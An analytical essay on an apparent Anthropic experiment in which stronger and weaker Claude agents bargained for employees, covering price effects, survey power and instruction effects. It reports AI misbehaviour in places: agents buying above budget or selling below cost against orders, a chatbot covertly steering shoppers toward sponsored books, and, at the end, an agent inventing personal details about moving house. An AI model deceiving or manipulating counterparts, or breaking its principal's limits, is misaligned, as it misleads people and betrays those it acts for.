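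Without that information, it is also hard to judge how much $2.68 matters on a single sale. The seller's choice of model shifted more than a quarter of the amount to be divided if the two sides of a typical $20 deal had $10 to divide, but about 7% if they had $40.

The two effects nearly cancel when both sides have Opus. The regression predicts a price only $0.23 higher ($2.68 − $2.45) than in a deal between two Haiku agents. One person who upgrades from Haiku to Opus gains about $14 from better prices, at the expense of the people they trade with. If everyone upgrades, prices end up roughly where they started, and the group as a whole gains nothing from them. Any benefit to the group has to come from better matches or more of them.

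### Average prices by pairing

Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller dealt with a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The appendix has the averages for the other two pairings, which make it doubtful that this 30% difference shows how much more a buyer pays for having a weak agent. The last column of this table gives the differences that the regression would predict for the same item.

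| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Deals | Average price | Compared with Haiku to Haiku | Regression's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | 115 | $18.63 | −$1.06 | +$0.23 |
| Opus | Haiku | 93 | $24.18 | +$4.49 | +$2.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | 104 | $18.84 | −$0.85 | −$2.45 |
| Haiku | Haiku | 52 | $19.69 | 0 | 0 |

The raw average prices don't fit together well. Opus sellers got much more than Haiku sellers when the buyer had Haiku ($24.18 against $19.69), but slightly less when the buyer had Opus ($18.63 against $18.84). Taken literally, these averages would mean that having Opus helps a seller only when the buyer has the weaker model.

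A more likely explanation is that the four groups of deals involved different goods. Suppose a jacket always sold for $40 and a mug for $10, whichever models were trading. If ten deals between Opus sellers and Haiku buyers included five jackets and five mugs, the average would be $25. If ten deals between Opus agents included three jackets and seven mugs, the average would be $19, and the $6 gap would come from the mix of goods rather than from bargaining.

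A small difference in the mix of goods can distort the real averages. The 93 sales from Opus to Haiku brought in $516 more than they would have at the Opus-to-Opus average, and about a dozen $65 items in place of $20 ones would account for all of that. The regression avoids this problem by comparing each item with itself, and it attributes $2.45 of the $5.55 gap to the buyer's model. The other $3.10 comes from the mix of goods, chance, or something the equation leaves out.

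The equation assumes that an Opus seller gains $2.68 whichever model the buyer uses, but Opus might do especially well against Haiku. Anthropic could test this by adding a term for deals in which both agents run on Opus, although with only 161 useful items the estimate would probably be too imprecise to settle the question. Until someone does this on a larger market, $2.45 is a better estimate of a Haiku buyer's disadvantage than the 30% gap in raw averages.

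### Deals made and deals taken from others

The extra deals may also overstate what Opus would add if everyone had it, because an Opus agent can take a sale from a Haiku agent. Suppose Farah and Gil are each selling a desk lamp, and only one colleague wants to buy one. Farah's agent runs on Opus and gets the sale, while Gil's runs on Haiku and sells nothing. Comparing the two models would show one extra deal for Opus, but giving Gil Opus as well would not produce a second buyer.

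Rivalry like this makes the measured gap twice as large as the winner's gain. Suppose everyone would close five deals with equally good agents, and each Opus user takes one deal from a Haiku user. The counts become six and four, a gap of two deals, although the total number of deals hasn't changed. Those counts are close to the 6.3 and 4.2 deals in the mixed runs. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's result, and fixed effects don't remove it.

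Comparing whole markets gives a rough test of whether Opus agents took deals from Haiku agents. If they took none, a market where all 69 people had Opus should reach 6.3 deals each, or about 218 in total. If all their extra deals came at the expense of Haiku agents, an all-Opus market should have about as many deals as the mixed markets, which averaged 182.

Run A had 186 deals, which suggests that nearly all of the advantage came from rivalry. But subtracting Run A and the two mixed runs from the total of 782 leaves 232 deals for Run D, more than the test predicts even without any rivalry. The two counts differ even though the agents worked under the same conditions in both runs, except that staff could watch Run A.

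Two markets that should have been alike differed by 46 deals, more than the 36-deal difference the test needs to detect, so Project Deal can't settle whether stronger agents enlarged the market or mainly competed for the same sales. The estimate of 2.07 deals fairly describes what one person gained by having Opus while half of their colleagues had Haiku, but multiplying it by 69 isn't a valid way to predict the effect of upgrading everyone.

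Answering the question would require running all-Opus, all-Haiku and mixed markets many times. Anthropic later used this kind of repetition in Project Swap.

### Earlier results from simulated haggling

Anthropic considers its price findings similar to those in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from the chip game study. Zhu and Sun's team had AI agents bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, though no one bought anything. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another AI model had estimated, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. Nine models each played both roles, against one another and against themselves, and each negotiation could last up to thirty rounds.

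To measure the cost of a weak agent, Zhu and colleagues compared a strong bargainer, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. When DeepSeek-R1 played both buyer and seller, the buyer got 6% off the retail price. A GPT-3.5 buyer got 3% off from the same seller, and a DeepSeek-R1 buyer got 17% off when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

Buyers with weak agents paid 1% to 2% more than in the even match, and sellers with weak agents took in 7% to 14% less. The researchers describe the sellers' losses as lost profit, but the percentages in their table are based on the amount the buyer paid. The loss of profit would be larger. If a seller has costs of $80 and the price falls from $100 to $86, revenue falls 14%, but profit falls 70%, from $20 to $6. The average payment was around $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect the house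 sales.

In these simulations the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Project Deal's two price effects were almost equal, at $2.68 and $2.45, but their margins of error are too wide to rule out a moderate imbalance in either direction. The buyer's first offer may also have more influence in Project Deal, because an item such as a used folding bike has no retail price for the buyer's agent to start from.

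Zhu and colleagues also tested six Qwen models of different sizes. The larger ones generally got better terms both as buyers and as sellers, which is the closest parallel to Anthropic's comparison of a large and a small Claude model. But getting the best prices didn't always produce the most profit. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had the highest profit rate as a seller but completed few deals, so it made less in total than models with lower profit rates and more sales. In Project Deal, by contrast, Opus got better prices and also made more deals.

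A weak agent can make a worse mistake than haggling badly, which is to accept a deal it was told to reject. The simulated buyers had orders to reject any deal above their budget, and the sellers to reject any price below cost. Some of the budgets were deliberately too low for an acceptable deal, so the right decision was to walk away, but several agents agreed to a deal anyway.

| Model | Bought above budget (%) | Sold below cost (%) |
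|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

The three weak models have the worst rates in both columns. Among the others, better bargainers don't always stay within their limits more reliably. OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall, but it went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini did. For someone delegating a large purchase, going over budget once could cost far more than years of slightly worse prices.

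Agents also bargained less hard when they had plenty of money. The discount they obtained was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest, because they tended to accept any price they could afford. Some paid more than the retail price after telling the seller how much they had. Project Deal's buyers were in a similar position for most purchases, since each had $100 and the median item cost $12. Rowan's agent announced its $100 limit before anyone had offered it a bike, much like the simulated buyers who disclosed their budgets, but the seller didn't take advantage.

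### Whether a stronger model always bargains better

In Project Deal, a "stronger" model is one that is more capable in general, which doesn't necessarily make it a tougher negotiator. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models in simulated supply chains. In one test, where the retail price was high enough to leave a lot of profit to divide, buyers using GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal, while buyers using the far more capable GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. These figures exclude deals in which either side accepted a loss.

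The weaker model was also less reliable. It failed to reach a deal in 15.4% of cases, and 11.8% of its deals left somebody with a loss. Even allowing for this, its expected profit as a buyer was $2,782, well above GPT-5.2's. The study's explanation is that more capable models reach more balanced outcomes, with the stronger model tending towards an even split. These results cover all of each model's deals, not just those between a strong agent and a weak one, so they don't directly contradict Project Deal. But they are a good reason not to assume that the next, more capable model will extract even more from its opponents. A model that tends towards even splits could get its owner a worse price and still be better at reaching agreement.

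Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, measured something that Project Deal could not, which is the share of the available gains that an agent captures. Their benchmark, from Alibaba, gives an AI agent ¥100,000 and a simulated year in which to run online shops. The agent has to buy its stock from suppliers by haggling over chat. Each supplier has a hidden minimum price, and the products have a public reference price at which the agent can expect to resell them. The bargaining range is the distance between the two:

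share captured = (reference price − price paid) ÷ (reference price − supplier's minimum)

In one case from the benchmark, a product had a reference price of ¥199.75 and a hidden minimum of ¥101.27, which left ¥98.48 to bargain over. The supplier opened at ¥149.81, so an agent that accepted immediately would have captured 51% of that range.

Across eighteen models, the average share ran from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7. Accepting every opening quote would score about 0.50, so Kimi K2.6 got about a fifth of what was left to win by haggling, and Claude Opus 4.7 a little over three fifths. For the product above, those averages would mean paying about ¥141 and ¥120. The gap of ¥21 per unit is around 15% of the higher price. That is similar in proportion to the gaps between Opus and Haiku, although it separates the best and worst of eighteen models from several companies.

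Fixed rules, rather than rival agents, set the suppliers' prices and concessions in *E-Commerce Bench*, and a language model only put these decisions into words. This makes the scores easier to compare, because every agent negotiated against the same rules and none could take a bargain away from another. But the benchmark can't show what happens when both sides use a stronger model, as in an all-Opus market. The scores count each deal equally, whatever its size, and leave out negotiations that the agent abandoned.

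Fan and colleagues also found that the best bargainer, Claude Opus 4.7, finished only eighth in total assets, with an average of ¥259,000. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked seventh at bargaining but finished first, with ¥1,431,000, because it bought and sold on a much larger scale. Newer models from the same company did not always haggle better, either. Claude Opus 4.8 captured 0.662 of the bargaining range, compared with its predecessor's 0.811, but made about two and a half times as much profit over the year.

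## Whether people noticed that they had the weaker agent

Losing a few dollars on each item is a bigger problem if people can't tell they're losing them. Anthropic writes that people with Haiku "didn't seem to notice" their disadvantage and, more strongly, that the inequality was "imperceptible to the participants". Its survey is compatible with both statements but too small to establish the second. The fairness ratings might not have shown the disadvantage even if everyone had noticed it.

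### Worse off, unfairly treated, dissatisfied or aware

Celine's folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Suppose she would have accepted $30. With Haiku she ends up $27 worse off than with Opus, but still $8 better off than if she had kept the bike. She might reasonably think $38 is a fair price for a ten-year-old bike that needs work, and be glad of the space in her hallway, without knowing that another agent could have got her $65.

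Being worse off, thinking a deal is unfair, being dissatisfied with it and knowing that another agent would have done better are four different things. For example, a seller can be annoyed about a price that no agent could have improved, and a buyer can be delighted with what she bought even if she thinks the price was steep.

Anthropic used prices and deal counts to establish that people with Haiku were worse off on average. Its only evidence of whether they knew this was the survey, which asked about fairness and satisfaction and had people rank their results. None of the questions that Anthropic describes asked whether a different agent would have done better, or which run seemed to have the weaker one. The ranking comes closest, because it made people compare the work of different agents, although they didn't know they were doing so.

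### How people answered

Participants could see their results from all four runs when they answered the survey. Anthropic had not told them that the agents ran on different models, or which run was real. The nine people who started the survey but didn't finish it probably didn't distort the comparison much. Everyone had Opus in at least two of the four runs, so there was no separate group of Haiku users who could have quit because they were dissatisfied.

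On a fairness scale of 1 to 7, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Satisfaction with a deal, also on a scale of 1 to 7, was 0.217 points higher with Opus (p = 0.378). Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher (p = 0.345).

The price comparisons support the claim that Haiku users got worse deals, at least on average. These users did not call their deals less fair, report less satisfaction or rank the run lower to a statistically significant degree. Concluding that they didn't notice assumes that noticing would have changed their answers and that a survey this small would have detected the change. Both assumptions are much less certain than the claim about worse deals.

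### Fairness ratings that may cancel out

The fairness scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 meant fair to both. An average of 4 can come from people who thought every deal was fair, or from people who thought half their deals were unfair in one direction and half in the other.

Anthropic's report doesn't specify which party was at which end of the scale. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, a person's average rating could hide losses he had noticed. For example, a man whose Haiku agent sold his lamp too cheaply might give that sale a 5. If the agent also paid too much for a chair, he might give that purchase a 3. His average would be 4, the same as if he had thought both deals were fair.

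In the mixed runs this cancelling would have been almost complete. Haiku agents made 156 sales and 145 purchases, and Opus agents made 208 sales and 219 purchases. Imagine that everyone noticed the difference in every deal and moved their rating by a full point, with Haiku users complaining and Opus users admitting that they had done too well:

Haiku: 4 + (156 − 145) ÷ 301 = 4.04

Opus: 4 + (219 − 208) ÷ 427 = 4.03

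The averages would be about a hundredth of a point apart, which is also the size of the gap that Anthropic found.

If a rating of 1 instead meant unfair to the person answering, unfair sales and unfair purchases would both lower the average, and the nearly identical averages would be evidence that Haiku users didn't feel cheated. Separate averages for sales and purchases would avoid the problem under either reading.

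Judgments of fairness are a poor way to detect a price gap of two or three dollars. Nobody can say exactly what a used folding bike ought to cost, and someone who thought $12 was fair for a mug would probably have thought the same of $14. A person could easily notice that one run brought in less money and still see nothing unfair in any of its deals.

### How much the satisfaction result rules out

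The satisfaction scale doesn't have this problem, because a higher score is always better. Anthropic's estimate and p-value imply a standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the estimate, of about 0.246 points. From that one can work out a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data:

0.217 ± 1.96 × 0.246 = −0.27 to +0.70

Opus may have lowered satisfaction slightly, or raised it by as much as 0.7 points. To show that two things are practically equal, researchers usually choose the smallest difference that would matter and check that the whole interval falls within that difference in either direction. If half a point of satisfaction matters, this interval is too wide to show that satisfaction was practically equal.

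It is also unclear how much satisfaction should have fallen if people had noticed. The price gap was about an eighth of the average price. If people rated one in five deals a point lower because of it, average satisfaction would fall by 0.2 points, almost exactly what Anthropic estimated. The result is therefore at least as consistent with people noticing a little as with them noticing nothing.

Ratings of individual deals also leave out deals that never happened. People closed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, but someone whose Haiku agent failed to sell a jacket has no jacket deal to rate. Anthropic also asked about satisfaction with the whole bundle, which could have captured this, but the 0.217 points refer to individual deals.

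### Seventeen people against eleven

Ranking whole bundles takes missing deals into account, because people can see that one list is shorter than the other. Of the 28 people, 17 (61%) preferred their Opus run, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 78%. That range is consistent with three quarters of people preferring what Opus got them, but also with a slight preference for Haiku.

Anthropic used a sign test, which treats each person's choice as a coin toss. With 28 people, a 19 to 9 split gives a p-value of 0.087 and a 20 to 8 split gives 0.036, so at least 20 people had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant. The chance of reaching 20 depends on the share of people who truly prefer Opus.

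| True share who prefer their Opus run | Chance of a significant result with 28 people |
|---|---|
| 60% | 15% |
| 65% | 31% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 91% |

If the true share were 65%, the experiment would fail to detect it about seven times in ten. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 90 people with different models in the two runs. Only about half of participants got different models, so Anthropic would have needed around 180 volunteers.

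Even people who noticed every difference between their two runs wouldn't all rank the Opus run higher. To estimate roughly how many would, suppose they care only about money and make the same five trades in both runs. Opus improves each price by about $2.57 on average, with a standard deviation of about $9 across items. Over five independent trades, the expected gain is about $13 with a standard deviation of about $20, so roughly 74% of people would do better with Opus. The other 26% would correctly rank their Haiku run higher.

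Real bundles also contained different items. Someone who wanted a kayak would hardly mind paying $3 more for it if the other bundle had board games instead. Such differences push the share closer to 50%. The true share was therefore unlikely to be much above 75%, however observant people were, and if it was below 70%, the test had at best an even chance of detecting a preference.

The test also leaves out people's rankings of Runs A and D, in which everyone had Opus. People who had Haiku in both mixed runs could have compared those runs with A and D. This comparison would be less controlled, because their opponents were also stronger in the all-Opus runs, but it would add people to a very small sample.

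### One outcome instead of four

A good argument for Anthropic's worry doesn't depend on any of these p-values. Participants could compare four results for the same belongings. The owner of the lab-grown ruby could see that it had sold for $65 in one run and $35 in another, even though she didn't know why. Outside the experiment she would see only the $35, so it should be harder for people to notice that they have the weaker agent.

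Seeing the price of every deal wouldn't help a participant much either. Suppose Opus and Haiku could both trade the same items for her. With an average price difference of $2.57 and a standard deviation of $9, she would need about 100 such comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, but the average participant made between five and six deals in a run. Anthropic could find the gap because it had 782 deals and knew which model had made each one.

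This is a strong reason to expect unnoticed disadvantages in a market for second-hand goods, and would remain one even if a larger survey found that participants had preferred their Opus bundles. The survey adds less, because the data can't establish that people failed to notice the disadvantage when they had four results in front of them.

People were also less likely to notice because the sums were small, the money was a gift, and three of the four bundles were imaginary, which gave them little reason to study the lists closely. An agent that sold a house for 10% too little would be easier to catch than one that sold a mug for $2 too little, and a person selling a car through an agent would probably look up what similar cars cost. Many new goods have a published price, and someone who used the same agent for years could compare results with friends.

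### Whether users can judge other AI systems

Research on other kinds of AI help suggests that people's satisfaction rises with the quality of the help in some settings but not in others. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports a laboratory study in which 64 people got investment advice from AI systems. They seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. They were more satisfied with extroverted advisers, and trusted them more emotionally, even though those advisers gave worse advice. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that the most popular kind of help in the chip-trading game was not the one associated with the largest group gains.

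An agent's manner can't explain Project Deal's results as easily, because each participant's Opus and Haiku agents had the same style instructions. But if people judge an agent largely by its manner, they may give similar ratings to two agents that both talk like an exasperated cowboy, even when one sells the same bike for less.

Users of coding agents, on the other hand, did respond to a change of model. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) found a 5.86% difference in satisfaction between two successive versions of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model. Satisfaction was 7.83% lower with OpenAI's GPT-5 than with the newer Sonnet, and users sent GPT-5 32% fewer messages, often giving up earlier. Adding or removing a planning step changed satisfaction less, by 3.1%. Satisfaction doesn't directly measure quality, so these figures don't prove that the preferred model wrote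 better code.

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a seller who got $12 for a lamp has no similar test. This probably explains much of the contrast between coding and bargaining. An investor is more like the seller, because the effects of bad advice may take years to appear.

The interview before the trading may also have made people trust their agents too readily. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK each help build an AI agent to speak for them on household energy. Each person corrected a written description of themselves during an interview scheduled for an hour, then compared their own answers to three scenarios with the agent's. If the answers differed much, Fell updated the description and tried again. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

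The agents did less well on new scenarios. People sometimes answered that they neither supported nor opposed a proposal, but the agents never did. One proposal was to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent supported it and the person opposed it. The participants hadn't seen these answers when they judged their agents, and seeing their own agent's answer wouldn't have shown them that the others leaned the same way. Fell describes the process as an "overtrust engine". Twelve people are too few to show how common the effect is, and people's views on unfamiliar topics can change between surveys.

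If the interviews in Project Deal had a similar effect, they would have raised the ratings of both Opus and Haiku agents, since both used the same interview. That wouldn't create a false preference for either model, but it could make people less likely to look for faults in any of their deals.

An experiment with a bookselling chatbot comes closer to ordinary shopping, because people saw only one outcome. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the researchers told the chatbot to push those books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search engine that put sponsored books near the top.

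Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot had steered said they had noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, the figure fell to 14.6%, but the chatbot also became less persuasive. Chatbot users were nevertheless more satisfied with the experience than search users. When offered a dollar in place of their book, people the chatbot had steered kept the book about as often as everyone else.

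The harm in that experiment differed from the harm in Project Deal because the chatbot worked for a sponsor, while a Haiku agent worked for its owner but bargained less well. A sponsored book also wasn't necessarily a worse book. But the shoppers had read the conversation in which the chatbot steered them. People who receive only a list of completed deals have even less information for judging whether their agent served them well.

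Salvi and colleagues then told participants which books were sponsored and let them choose between the book and the dollar again. In the three groups where the chatbot had pushed sponsored books, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, from roughly a third, so most people who had kept it still wanted it. In Project Deal, Anthropic revealed which run was real after its survey but reports no second round of ratings. Asking again after people knew which model had made each deal would have measured how many of them minded.

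## Whether telling an agent how to bargain made a difference

Participants in Project Deal couldn't choose their model, but they could tell Claude in the interview how they wanted their agent to bargain. Anthropic found no sign that good instructions could make up for having Haiku, the weaker model. Requests for aggressive bargaining had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, and Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. That may be true, but the experiment measured the effect of instructions less reliably than the effect of the model, and two other research teams have found that instructions matter a great deal.

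### Style, tactics and limits

Participants gave their agents instructions about style (how to talk), tactics (how to bargain) and limits (what prices to ask for, accept or pay). Rowan's exasperated cowboy persona was a style instruction. For tactics, Brian told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Mark, who would be trading with coworkers, wanted them to think of him as "nice and not a haggler".

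Style and tactics can overlap. Rowan asked for an agent that played a cowboy who would be so much happier if he just got the thing he was negotiating for. This appeal for sympathy might lower a price, but it also shows the seller how badly the buyer wants the item.

The agents could follow instructions about style. When Rowan's agent advertised a white dog plushie, it described itself leaning against a fence post and gazing at the sunset, and it complained of drought, dust storms and "the existential weight of the open range". It used the same voice to sell a jack-o'-lantern painted on cardboard. *Personality engineering with AI agents*, a 2026 article on research methods, claims more generally that AI agents keep up an assigned personality better than people do, and can stay dominant even when the other side makes emotional appeals.

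Anthropic cites the agent that talked like a cowboy as a reason to doubt that its agents were bad at following instructions. This is good evidence that they could follow instructions about style, but weaker evidence that they could follow instructions about tactics. An agent can keep up a drawl without putting a deal at risk, whereas hard bargaining means opening low, refusing reasonable offers and sometimes losing the deal. A model trained to be helpful might keep up the accent and still give way on price. Comparing the first offers of buyers like Brian's agent with those of other buyers would test this directly, but Anthropic's estimates cover only final results.

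### What aggressive instructions changed

Anthropic had Claude read every interview and judge whether the person had asked for aggressive bargaining. According to the experiment's technical appendix, about 41% had, which would be 28 of the 69 participants. Anthropic then compared their results with everyone else's.

Items from sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Those that sold went for roughly $6 more, over twice the $2.68 that sellers gained from having Opus. Anthropic attributes almost all of the $6 to the aggressive sellers' asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average.

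To separate bargaining from asking prices, Anthropic looked at where each sale fell between the seller's minimum and asking price:

share captured = (sale price − minimum) ÷ (asking price − minimum)

Suppose an item has an asking price of $40 and a minimum of $20, and it sells for $32. The agent has captured $12 of the $20 between the minimum and the asking price, or 60%. Now suppose an aggressive seller has a better item, with an asking price of $60 and a minimum of $30, and it sells for $48. That agent has captured $18 of $30, also 60%. The aggressive seller got $16 more, but his agent bargained no better within its limits.

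With this adjustment, the advantage of aggressive sellers shrank to $0.95 (p = 0.275). The dollar unit is puzzling because Anthropic describes the outcome as a fraction. Anthropic may have multiplied that fraction by a typical gap between asking price and minimum. If the gap were $20, $0.95 would correspond to just under five percentage points. The footnote gives no conversion, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the p-value would be the same in either unit.

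Aggressive buyers did no better. They paid $0.56 more than other buyers (p = 0.778), though this could easily be chance.

The adjustment for sellers may also remove part of the effect of hard bargaining, because a high asking price can be one of the tactics. Suppose the owner of the $40 item had asked for $60 instead, kept the minimum at $20, and sold it for $36. He would be $4 better off than with the sale at $32, but the share captured would fall from 60% to 40%, so by this measure his agent would have bargained worse.

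Anthropic was right to remove the difference in asking prices if the aggressive sellers simply owned better things. But if they asked more for similar things, some of the $6 came from their asking prices, which are themselves instructions to the agent. The data can't distinguish these explanations, because no seller named two asking prices for the same item.

Agents also had some freedom over asking prices. Working from the same interview, agents opened the bidding for the lab-grown ruby at $60 in one case and $40 in another, so at least one must have departed from whatever price the seller had named. The model can therefore affect how an agent uses its limits.

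### Comparing instructions with models

Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions. Those who asked for aggressive bargaining may have had more valuable belongings or more experience selling. Nobody's instructions changed between runs, so Anthropic had to compare different people to study aggression, and fixed effects can't remove these differences between them.

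Claude's judgments of the interviews add some error. If one in ten people in each group belonged in the other, a true difference of $2.00 would be measured as $1.60. The comparison group also combined people like Mark, who asked for friendliness, with people who gave no instructions about tactics.

This table compares the estimates, with approximate 95% confidence intervals worked out from the p-values.

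| Outcome | Aggressive instructions | Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points (−8 to +18) | +6.6 points (0 to +13) |
| Price received by sellers | +$0.95 after adjustment (−$0.80 to +$2.70) | +$2.68 (+$0.30 to +$5.10) |
| Price paid by buyers | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to +$4.50) | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) |

The estimated effects of aggressive instructions and of Opus on the chance of a sale are nearly the same size, and neither is statistically significant. For buyers, the estimates link Opus to lower prices and aggressive instructions to higher ones, but the confidence interval for aggressive instructions is wide enough to include a saving as large as the one from Opus.

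The model had a statistically significant effect and instructions did not, but showing that the model's effect was larger requires a test of the difference between the two. For buyers, that difference is $3.01, with a standard error of about $2.20 if the errors in the two estimates are independent, which gives a p-value of about 0.18. People also made about two more deals each with the stronger model, but Anthropic reports no matching estimate for instructions.

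The re-runs in Project Swap give better support, because Anthropic itself varied the instructions and still found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

### Bargaining over a used Toyota

Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat in tension with *Agentic Interactions*, a 2025 study by the economists Imas, Lee and Misra. They asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would bargain over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide if they made a deal. At a price of $20,500, the seller gained $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

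Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling. They could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting them, and they earned a bonus based on their average gain in the two roles. Everyone had the same car, limits and goal. This removes the main difficulty in Project Deal, where a seller might get more simply because she owned something better.

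Imas and colleagues tested whether more than luck explained the variation in results. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of it, while the text of their instructions explained 63%. The researchers calculated the second figure using embeddings, which turn a text into a long list of numbers that represent its meaning. A long list can also fit chance patterns, so 63% may be too high unless the researchers corrected for this.

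Imas also writes in his slides that better models made "not much of a difference" to the results, which is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's conclusion.

The agents weren't told who had written their instructions, but Imas and colleagues found that the writers' gender and personality still helped predict the outcomes, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. Results varied at least as much between agents as between human negotiators. The researchers also found that some kinds of people were better than others at instructing an agent to pursue their goals effectively, an ability they call "machine fluency."

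### A tournament of prompts

Instructions also mattered in a much larger experiment. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for 451 negotiating agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the main round, every agent faced every other agent twice in each of several roles and settings, including the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

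The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and understanding the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. They then estimated how each score related to the results:

outcome = baseline + *w* × warmth + *d* × dominance + chance

Warm agents reached more deals. Over all negotiations, they also earned more points in the rental and job negotiations (p < 0.001) and got better prices in the chair negotiations (p = 0.012). Among negotiations that ended in a deal, though, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. Dominant agents were also more likely to end up with no deal.

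The warmer agent can earn less per deal and still average more points, because it reaches more deals. In an invented example, it reaches a deal nine times in ten and earns 50 points each time, for an average of 45 per negotiation. A tougher agent that earns 60 points per deal but reaches one only seven times in ten averages 42.

An agent can also be both warm and firm. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a prompt called "Therapist 2.0", which told the agent to build rapport above all, then use what it had learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. Agents with this prompt did well both at reaching deals and at getting good terms. Another prompt, "The Art of the Deal", called for ruthless tactics, which often drove the other agents away. Anthropic's yes-or-no label for aggression would probably have put both prompts in the same group.

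The prompt for NegoMate, the overall winner, told the agent to prepare before each negotiation by working out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. This is far more specific guidance than "negotiate hard".

Because the agents faced the same opponents in the same scenarios, consistent differences in their results must come largely from their prompts. It is less certain that warmth itself caused the better results, because entrants chose how warm to make their prompts, and experienced negotiators may have written prompts that were both warmer and better in other ways. The p-values also don't measure the size of the effects, and with 180,098 negotiations, even a small effect can be statistically significant.

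### Why the results may differ

Whether models or instructions matter more depends partly on how much each varies. Project Deal compared two very unequal models, but it measured instructions by whether a participant had asked for aggression in a short chat. The competition's prompts ranged from therapeutic to ruthless, and the people who wrote them were trying to win. Project Deal might have found a larger effect of instructions if some participants had written a page of strategy. Imas and colleagues would have less reason to expect a difference between models if the ones they compared were close in ability.

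In the other two experiments, people also wrote their own instructions and could revise them after seeing how their agents performed. Anthropic's participants could not revise theirs this way. Their system prompts all came from the same kind of interview, which probably made the instructions more alike. That could be an advantage of the interview, because being bad at writing prompts would put a person at less of a disadvantage.

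Chance was also a bigger problem in Project Deal. NegoMate took part in nearly 400 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan, while the average Anthropic employee made about 23 deals across all four runs. Those deals involved very different objects, often at low prices. Skill can't change the price of a $12 item by much, but a good strategy for the Toyota could move the price by hundreds of dollars.

Another difference is that an agent in the competition lost a negotiation if it drove its opponent away, while a seller in Project Deal could wait for another buyer. Aggression should therefore have done less harm in Project Deal. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports from an interview that Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with rudeness. Someone desperate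 for the market's only bicycle would be in that position.

Instructions might also help weak models more than strong ones. About three quarters of the agents across Project Deal's four runs used Opus, which may bargain sensibly without advice. Anthropic could estimate the effect of aggressive instructions on Haiku agents alone, but the estimate would be imprecise because the two mixed runs included only about 69 of them. A better test would assign tactics at random, as Anthropic did with models.

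Mark cared about what his colleagues thought of him, so we can't tell from prices whether his instructions worked. In the competition, Vaccaro and colleagues measured the impression each agent left on its counterpart, and warm agents left better ones (p < 0.001). The ratings came from AI agents, but in a separate check they correlated moderately with human ratings (r = 0.576). If warm agents also leave better impressions among coworkers, Mark may have got what he asked for even if he paid a dollar or two more.

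## Honesty, private information and manipulation when agents deal with each other

While two agents were arranging the free day with a dog, one apologised for a slow reply, writing that "life got busy with moving into my new place" and hinting at a long story about a chair. Anthropic calls such invented details confabulated. It suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online and didn't fully appreciate that it was an AI agent.

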